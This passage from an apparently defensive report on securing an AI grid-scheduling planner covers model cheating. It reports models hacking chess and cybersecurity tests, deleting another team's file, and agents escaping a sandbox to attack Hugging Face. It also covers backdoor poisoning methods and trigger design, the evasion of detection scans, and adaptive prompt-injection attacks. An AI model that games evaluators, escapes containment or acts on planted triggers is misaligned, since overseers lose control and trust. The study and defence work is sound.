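| Scalable oversight | Helpers assist people in judging work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
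| Iterated amplification | A model trained by imitation improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Helpers test or inspect the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation gives the system little reason to exploit anything, but it also limits performance to roughly the level of the people it copies. Auditing tools are safer than reward models because their results do not train the system, but they can lose that advantage if developers keep adjusting a failed system until it passes. FAR.AI expects this to happen because companies will not want to abandon an expensive model after a single failed check.

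Human feedback can correct a reward model during training. The reward model also needs to be right only about outputs the current version of the system is likely to produce. But this depends on people noticing the mistakes before the system has learned to rely on them, and people can be fooled too. FAR.AI mentions a system that learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

If the utility trains the planner on its evaluator's scores, the evaluator becomes a helper of this kind. The planner would then learn to produce schedules that the evaluator overrates, and a test using the same evaluator would show excellent results. FAR.AI worries less about an aligned main system, partly because a sufficiently advanced one might repair itself. The utility's planner cannot repair itself, and it directs live equipment, so the utility has to worry about both the planner and the evaluator.

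### What happens when a model can game its task

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect by optimising language models against a reward model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The smaller model's scores kept rising, but past a certain point the larger model's scores for the same answers kept falling. If the smaller model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the answers should have kept improving, so this result looks more like the example with the hidden overload. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

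More recent tests look at reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The task left it no honest way to win, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

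Models also cheat on tasks that they could sometimes solve honestly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read answers from the test system's files. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, so blocking one shortcut made others more common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

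The newest comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table shows some of the results. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
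| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A planner that cuts costs by using up someone else's safety margin would make much the same mistake.

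Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when they had no examples to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A utility that uses several agents should therefore keep rejected schedules out of their shared records, because the agents may learn from them how to fool the evaluator.

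In the most serious known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

The evidence for everyday use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking. We can't calculate a failure rate from these complaints because nobody has verified them and nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unreported.

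These results support part of each side's case in the 2023 debate. Models find and use loopholes without any outside attacker, as the respondent expected. But GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheated least, so capability alone does not make an agent exploit every loophole it could find. Training probably explains much of the difference, although models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

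None of these tests measured software that explicitly compares thousands of schedules. A language model can learn not to exploit a loophole, but an optimiser will use any loophole its search reaches if the resulting schedule scores high enough. A low cheating rate is therefore a good reason to choose a particular language model for reading requests or proposing schedules, but it isn't evidence that the scheduling software's scoring rule is sound.

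### Limiting what the search can exploit

The cheapest defence is to search less. The utility can start from schedules that engineers have already used, allow only modest changes, and stop when further searching would bring gains that are small compared with s. In the example with the hidden overload, comparing 10 schedules instead of a million cuts the chance of encountering a faulty one from near certainty to 0.1%.

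Quantilisation allows a larger search without always choosing the top-scoring schedule. The planner draws schedules from a trusted source, such as a model trained on past schedules, and picks one at random from the best-scoring tenth. If one schedule in 10,000 from that source is faulty, the chance of picking a faulty one is at most one in 1,000, however many the planner draws. On most days, the chosen schedule will cost somewhat more. The protection is also weaker if the source is a model that produces faulty schedules more often than the engineers did.

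A conservative evaluator lowers the scores of schedules it has little evidence for. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change which schedule ranks first, so the reduction has to be larger for schedules unlike those in the utility's records. The evaluator will therefore reject some good new schedules along with the bad ones.

Using several evaluators also helps if they make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of four evaluators with independent errors of equal size halves s, and with it the overrating in the example with equally good schedules. Taking the lowest of the four scores protects better against a rare fault, because a bad schedule then scores well only if all four evaluators overrate it. Neither method helps if all four use the same wrong line rating. FAR.AI warns that an input that fools one model often fools others, so four language models from the same supplier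 are a poor substitute for four different methods.

The final check should not influence the search. If an independent evaluator scores only the chosen schedule, its score is right on average, because its errors did not affect which schedule was chosen. An interlock offers similar protection as long as the planner never trains on what the interlock blocks.

That protection disappears if the planner keeps submitting schedules until one passes. If a check misses 1% of faulty schedules and the misses are independent, a planner that submits 100 different faulty schedules has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. So after one rejection, the utility should run the conventional schedule and have an engineer find out what went wrong, without automatically feeding the result back to the planner.

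The utility can also compare predicted and actual costs every day, for both the planner's schedules and the conventional schedules it runs. Bad demand forecasts would affect both kinds. If only the planner's schedules keep costing more than predicted, and the gap widens when the planner searches longer, the search is probably exploiting errors in the evaluator.

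## Securing the weights, the training data and the supplier

A cautious search and a reliable evaluator do little good if somebody altered the planner before the utility switched it on. Tampering makes up a larger share of the planner's risk than of a public API's, because few people can attack the planner afterwards. As an invented example, suppose attacks on the running planner have a 9% chance of succeeding in a given year, and there is a 1% chance that somebody tampered with the model beforehand. Tampering is then about a tenth of the risk. If securing the meters and the outage requests cuts that 9% to 1%, tampering becomes half of the risk, although its probability is still 1%.

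Poisoning could also harm all of a public API's customers at once. But most people who want to misuse a public model can find a jailbreak more easily than they can plant a backdoor.

### How much poison a model needs

To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes training documents in which a trigger comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. If the trigger appears nowhere else, the clean data has no examples in which a different behaviour follows it.

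*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would put large models out of most attackers' reach.

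Gibberish is probably one of the easier things to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues did test this, with a more dangerous backdoor, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The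 table shows how often the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Standard tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix, so a filter looking for suspicious sample conversations would have missed them. However, these results required roughly half a million poisoned documents. In the one training run that used 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what the backdoor has to do.

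For a planner, a naturally occurring trigger is more worrying because the attacker never has to get a message to the planner. The name of a rarely used power line would work well, since it would seldom come up in tests but an honest engineer would eventually type it in.

Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often comments posted on public web pages would get in. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Together, these figures mean that an attacker could get a comment into the data through about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, fewer than 7,000 of which would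 accept comments. Half a million poisoned pages would take about 13 million comments, which somebody would be much more likely to notice.

### A small private training set

The same pattern holds for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

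If a utility fine-tunes its planner on its own records, attackers can no longer poison the planner through public comments. But an employee or contractor who can edit those records may need to add only a few hundred to poison it. A small set of records is also easier to check. At a minute per record, one person could read 5,000 records in about two weeks, whereas nobody can read all the data behind a large public model.

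Software can help review the training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. A language model could pick out poisoned conversations by rating samples of the training data, though its precision fell as they became rarer. Encouragement to violence is easy to notice, but a poisoned grid record might contain only a plausible wrong number. The utility should therefore also compare the records with an independent copy, such as the original meter logs.

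### Whether the buyer would find a backdoor

Asking a model questions is a poor way to find a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's question-based audits found the hidden loyalty 0% of the time when the auditors didn't know whom the model served, and at most 17% of the time when they did. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor reported a hidden rule in all ten checks of a backdoored model, but also in nine of ten checks of a clean one. It named the correct trigger in nine checks of the backdoored model and in none of the clean one, so an auditor's specific suspicion may be informative even when its yes-or-no verdict is not.

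A buyer who has the weights can do better by scanning the model for backdoors. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to leak the examples that poisoned them. It then looks for phrases that capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, or that make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

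In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. Their best approach tried about 24,000 random word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but Hughes and colleagues had put it on the list themselves. An auditor would have to guess the trigger, which is much harder if it is a phrase or a topic.

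The most promising results come from comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the differences between the two sets of weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor was among the top ten. An attacker who expects this check can defeat it by rearranging the model's internal units. Methods that compare the two models' behaviour on ordinary text would still work against this, but an attacker can defeat those with a different kind of training. A utility should therefore use both kinds of method, though neither will help if the base model itself was poisoned.

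This gives a utility good reason to do its own fine-tuning or to insist on receiving both sets of weights. It should not treat a clean scan as permission to relax the interlocks.

### Who could steal the weights

The weights are worth stealing because a thief gets an expensively trained model without paying for the training. A 2024 RAND report cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with it. Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report, counts 38 distinct attack routes in it in a summary titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sets levels of protection by the strongest attacker each should withstand, and the last column of the table applies these levels to the utility.

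| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying known tricks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker who finds an exposed server |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An extortion gang, or an aggrieved engineer |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A state collecting data on many utilities |
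| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A state determined to black out this city |

There is little public evidence about which security levels AI developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated FAR.AI talk, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. Plans for the highest levels are also vague. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical commentary, reports that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states and that Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, though either company may have changed its policy since. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a task force has been working to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. A utility should assume for now that a determined state could obtain the weights of any commercial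 model.

An attacker who steals a public API's model can strip out its safeguards, as with any open-weight model. Stealing the planner's weights instead gives the attacker a private copy on which to rehearse attacks. In the earlier campaign example, a 2% chance of success per attempt gave the attacker a 9% chance overall. If practice on a stolen copy raises the chance per attempt to 90%, the campaign succeeds about 98% of the time against the same detector, because there are few failed attempts to detect.

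The utility should store its rules for accepting outage requests and its interlock settings separately from the language model. A thief who steals only the model then won't know these checks, which makes the copy less useful.

The planner's weights are too small for their size to offer much protection against theft. RAND notes that the weights of leading models can take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot. A planner with 4 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 8 gigabytes and fits on a USB stick. The utility can compensate by letting programs send requests to the model but not read the weights file, since hardly anyone needs to copy it.

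### Weaknesses inherited from the base model

Few utilities could afford to train a language model from scratch, so a custom planner usually starts from a base model that thousands of other organisations also use. Both the utility and its attackers benefit when other people find flaws in that model.

Attacks often carry over between related models, as the Shade attacker and the reused DeepSeek jailbreak showed. In each case the models were successive versions from one developer, so the results are indirect evidence about a private fine-tune, which may resemble its base more closely than a new version resembles an old one.

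The evidence on inherited backdoors is mixed. Backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but later training on clean preference data disabled it. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after later training, the opposite of Hu and colleagues' result. One group planted a mild preference between brands and the other a fixed command, which may explain the disagreement. A utility can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a base model.

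Fine-tuning may itself trigger a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. Compressing a model to run on smaller hardware can also activate hidden behaviour, according to research that Smith and Ingram describe. The utility therefore has to scan the exact version it will run, because a clean scan of the original download doesn't show that the modified version is safe.

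Model files can also contain malware. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face with malware that could run as soon as someone loaded the file. They advise opening models in an isolated environment first, and checking a digital signature or checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the utility has the file the supplier released, but not that the model is free of poisoning.

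Fixes to software and models often reach copies late. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 applications on three sites that host AI models. About 14% were running outdated components with known flaws that could let attackers run code. Another 27 applications contained backdoors, some of which had lasted over a year and spread when people cloned the application. These flaws were in the surrounding software rather than the weights, but a fine-tuned model has a similar problem. When the base model's developer releases a corrected version, the utility has to repeat its fine-tuning and validation before it can use that version, and attackers can read about the flaw in the meantime.

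### People with legitimate access

RAND expects protection against insiders only at SL3 and above, so a developer still working towards that level may have little defence against its own staff. RAND adds in a later report that research ideas can leak through conversations or a visible screen. A utility has fewer secrets of that kind, but its engineers, administrators and installer may all be able to edit training records or replace the model file.

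Requiring two people to approve each change makes sabotage by insiders much less likely. Suppose ten people can change the planner and each has a 1% chance of being willing to sabotage it. There is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them is willing, but only a 0.4% chance that at least two are. The benefit disappears if the second person approves changes without reading them, or if one person can use both logins.

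An insider seeking profit could also train the planner to favour one generating company's plants, much as Lamerton and Roger's models favoured one politician. Unlike most auditors, the utility can list everyone who would benefit, so it can swap the companies' names in otherwise identical inputs and see whether the schedule changes. When Lamerton and Roger tried a similar swap, with auditors who knew exactly what to look for, the model showed loyalty to the politician it was meant to favour 18% of the time and to each of four others 4–8% of the time. The test is easier with a planner, because it produces numbers that the utility can compare across thousands of runs.

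### A supplier that can change the model

A supplier that hosts or updates a model can change how it behaves, and the US government has argued in court that this power is itself a danger. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions.

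On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

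The government can be concerned without suspecting that the supplier means harm. A military user could discover during a crisis that an update has made the model refuse an order, and research on backdoors suggests that a buyer who can only query the model would struggle to detect a hidden change beforehand. But Anthropic asked for its limits openly, which is very different from secret tampering. Every supplier that updates its model has the same power, so that power alone isn't evidence that one supplier is more dangerous than its competitors. The government could reply that a supplier that objects to certain uses is more likely to act on the objection.

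A utility faces a milder version of the problem with any supplier, even one that has never disagreed with it. A foreign supplier may also have to obey its own government, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in their December 2025 guidance.

Refusing all updates would remove one way for the supplier to change the model, but the planner would keep every weakness anyone discovers, like the outdated iPhones the Coruna kit attacked. Accepting every update immediately is also risky, because a new version can be easier to jailbreak, as Fable 5.1 was. The utility should be able to choose when to install an update and keep the previous version ready to run. The contract can guarantee that choice and reduce several other risks.

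| Contract term | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of components, including the base model and its version | Not knowing that a newly published flaw affects the planner | Poison in the base model's training data |
| Signed updates, installed only when the utility chooses | Tampering on the way from the supplier, and sudden changes | A dishonest or compromised supplier |
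| Hosting on the utility's own machines | Remote changes, or loss of service if the supplier cuts access | The utility has to guard the weights itself |
| A switch for AI features that the utility controls | Having to keep a faulty feature running | Useful only if the older software still works |
| Prompt notice when the supplier finds that the model gives bad advice | Learning of a fault only through an accident | Faults the supplier has missed |
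| Limits on the supplier's use of grid data | Network details ending up in another customer's model | Breaches that the utility can't see |

Local hosting will often be the hardest contract term to get. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret has good reason not to put copies in dozens of utilities, because attackers could steal them from any one of those sites. A utility that insists on local hosting will probably end up with an open-weight base model. The supplier then can't switch the planner off remotely, but attackers can practise on the same base model without stealing anything.

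## Testing and repairing a system that few people attack

A utility that hosts its own planner also has to find the planner's weaknesses itself. Ordinary use will reveal few of them, so the utility has to run the planner on simulated days and pay people to attack it. If these tests find no weaknesses, the utility still has to judge how likely it is that some remain.

### What a run of clean trials shows

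Suppose the planner draws up n schedules in a test and all of them are safe. If each schedule has the same chance p of being dangerous, independently of the others, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure, a result known as the rule of three.

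Showing that the planner fails less than once in 10,000 schedules therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 100 days of live operation at 300 schedules a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 47,000 trials. If the utility repairs the fault, it should start counting again because the planner has changed.

Independent test cases are hard to produce. A utility could create 30,000 cases by slightly varying the records of 100 past days, but for a fault that depends on the weather or the layout of the grid, they would provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. If none of those trials fails, the utility can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

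Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the program that checks the planner's test schedules misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. Suppose one in a million outage requests from honest contractors has a wording that makes the planner accept a false line rating. A test of 30,000 ordinary requests has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that wording will use it every time and succeed on nearly 100% of attempts. To measure the attacker's success rate, testers have to search for the worst input.

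### Defences that passed their own tests

Researchers have often searched badly for attacks. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading computer security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. The researchers who proposed the defence tested it by changing each image in the direction that should have increased the classifier's error, but when Carlini reran their attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. Carlini then reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. The researchers had an explanation for the odd result, but a rise in accuracy under attack should have made them suspect that the attack was faulty.

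Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests found flaws in most such defences, often using attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Carlini could judge a defence for image classifiers within two days, but he doubted that anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

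Nasr, Carlini and colleagues then tested 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most had originally let through almost no attacks, but against attackers who adapted to the defence, most failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of injected text, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones.

The results also depended on what the attacker knew. MELON, another of the defences, runs the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON beat it 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked beat it 95%. The PIGuard classifier let through 28% of adaptive attacks in the AutoDojo tests but 71% here, where the attacker could see its confidence score. The two tests used different models, so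 access to the score may explain only part of the gap.

The same model can also test as less secure when the attackers are stronger. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave groups of AI agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The target model had a routine task, such as booking a tutor, and the attackers tried to make it take a specific, unrelated action, such as recording a blood pressure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in virtually every scenario when the attackers ran on older Gemini models and had 150 attempts. When the attackers also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after 320.

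These figures probably overstate the danger to users of the finished product. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off Google's separate filters, and the unrelated actions were mostly harmless, which gave the target fewer signs of an attack. But the attackers could also have been stronger. In a test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios in which the model resisted attack fell from 35% to 5% when the strongest attacker could keep a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios.

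A faulty test can also make a system look less secure than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audits a prompt injection test that counted all 43 of its attacks, although 39 never reached the agent. The test also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw scored the same runs both ways, the attack success rate was 21.7% with the faulty rule and 1.2% with a correct one.

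Adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary results for a defence that checks an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before attackers adapted them and 2.6% afterwards. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the AutoDojo finding that restricting actions works better than looking for suspicious text.

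Schwinn and colleagues recall two checks from work on image classifiers. A bigger attack budget should produce more successes, and an attacker without limits should succeed. They found the second check hard to apply to language models, but it suits the planner well. Testers who control every meter and outage request should be able to make the planner produce a bad schedule, and if they can't, the test is probably broken.

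### Substitutes for millions of users

The utility can look for the worst inputs in several ways, but some of these methods may give outsiders information they could use in an attack.

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | What it may leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired red team with inside knowledge | Attacks that combine several channels, and weak rules | Ideas that a few people don't have | The design, and a list of unrepaired flaws |
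| Automated attackers | Wordings that work, retested after every update | Routes nobody told them about | The planner's prompts, if the attacker runs on another company's servers |
| Simulated plant | What a bad schedule does to equipment, and whether interlocks stop it | Anything the simulation leaves out | A detailed map of the grid |
| Public replica with a bounty | Unusual attacks from many people | Flaws in the parts the utility leaves out | A practice target for real attackers |
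| Findings on the base model's public version | Injections and jailbreaks that may carry over | The utility's own code, data and fine-tuning | Nothing new, but attackers can read them too |

Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence. The utility may prefer to keep its rules for accepting outage requests secret, and it can still do so after telling the testers. Secrecy may slow a real attacker, but the test should show what happens once an aggrieved engineer has leaked the rules. The red team can work on a copy with invented line names, so that its notes are less useful to a thief.

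A small hired team will find fewer successful attacks than a crowd. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. Automated attackers have improved since then, and the utility can rerun them every night. But most researchers keep their best attack programs private for fear of misuse. When Kurakin and colleagues tested a publicly available program, it broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own broke 6 with only 25 attempts at each. A supplier that tests with the public program may therefore overestimate how secure its system is.

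A public replica is the closest substitute for real exposure and the riskiest. The utility could put the model that reads outage requests online for an invented city and pay anyone who gets a false line rating past it. The replica should leave out the utility's fine-tuned weights, its real acceptance rules and everything about the grid. This would test the planner's most exposed part without revealing the rest. But an attacker who finds a flaw can keep it for the real planner, so a lack of bounty reports is weak evidence that the planner is secure, as Anthropic's classifiers showed.

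### What a test report should contain

A supplier may quote the utility an attack success rate for its own system alongside a competitor's higher one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken comparing rates measured in different ways to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Before comparing two rates, a buyer has to know what counted as success, which attacks the testers could choose from and what conditions they worked under. A supplier that counts only first attempts will report a much lower rate than one that counts a success if any of 50 attempts works.

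| What the report should give | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Versions of the model, rules and software, with the date | The owner relies on a result that an update has overtaken |
| The exact change that counted as a success | Correct behaviour counts as a successful attack |
| The share of attacks that reached the planner | An attack that never arrived looks like one the planner resisted |
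| What the attackers knew, how many attempts they had, and whether more attempts helped | A weak attack looks like a strong defence |
| Results for each channel | A good average hides one route that always works |
| How many sound schedules the defences blocked | A planner that refuses everything looks secure |
| Full logs, and every flaw still open | Nobody can check the score or repeat the attack |

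Testers can easily overlook attacks that never reach the agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, labels a trial inconclusive if the agent never met the attack and gave no warning. A low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if most attacks reached the agent.

### How long a fix takes to arrive

The closest survey figures on patching times for a public API come from companies that run ordinary software. *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports that another 74% take one to seven days. An API provider can probably update a filter about as fast, but retraining a model may take longer. Thailand4's *Kaspersky study* gives figures for industrial systems.

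| System | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary software in use | Serious flaws repaired within 24 hours | 9% of organisations |
| Ordinary software in use | Serious flaws repaired in one to seven days | 74% |
| Phones | Median time until the maker had a fix, from the Marine Corps study | 91 days |
| Industrial systems | Owner installs patches monthly | 31.4% of organisations |
| Industrial systems | Owner installs patches every few months | 46.9% |
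| Industrial systems | Owner installs patches once or twice a year | 12.4% |

The rows measure different things. The phone figure leaves out the time owners take to install a patch, and the industrial figures show only how often owners install patches. If a plant installs patches every three months, the average delay between a patch's release and its installation is about six weeks, on top of the time the manufacturer took to write it.

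Even the industrial figures may be too favourable. TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), based on a survey of 200 executives, found that 90% of organisations update frequently but only 24% cover more than 90% of their equipment. SC Media's *Suboptimal OT patching practices prevail* reports an earlier TXOne survey in which 85% did not patch regularly. Industrial habits are unlikely to have changed that much between surveys, so the questions probably differed. Another reason for caution is that TXOne sells industrial security products.

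### When waiting is the right decision

Industrial owners often have good reasons to delay patches. SecurityWeek reports that in the earlier TXOne survey, 47% of respondents worried about disruption and 41% held patches back until the vendor supported them. Updating the planner may also mean recertifying the system and repeating its 30,000 trials. A new version can bring new failures, as Fable 5.1 did.

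In an invented example, an untested update has a 10% chance of causing a fault that costs $1 million, and six weeks of testing would catch the fault. Installing the update immediately then costs $100,000 on average. The utility from the earlier example faces one campaign a year, with $50 million of damage if it succeeds. If the flaw the update repairs raises a campaign's chance of success from 9% to 10%, waiting six weeks costs about $58,000, so the utility should wait. If the flaw raises it to 30%, waiting costs about $1.2 million. Waiting costs more once the flaw is public, because more people may try to use it.

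Isolation can reduce the risk of waiting for a fix. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that owners who can't patch a control system within three days can at least control how much of it is exposed to the internet. The utility could similarly close the channel that the flaw depends on. If the flaw is in how the planner reads email, staff could type in the outage requests by hand until the fix is ready.

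Rolling back to the previous version protects against a bad update, but not against a flaw that both versions share. For a shared flaw, the utility needs its conventional scheduling software. Rollback requires the old version's rules and data formats as well as a saved copy of the model, and the old version may no longer run if somebody has since changed the database. The utility can be sure that rollback works only by occasionally switching back and drawing up a real schedule.

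### Rehearsing without the planner

If the conventional software fails too, staff have to run the grid by hand, and many industrial companies don't know whether they could. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they could partly do so, and 40% did not know. In a smaller SANS survey of security executives, all respondents to the question expected operations to continue through a complete compromise of the office network. The two groups answered different questions, but the executives' confidence was based on little testing, since only 14% reported routine technical tests.

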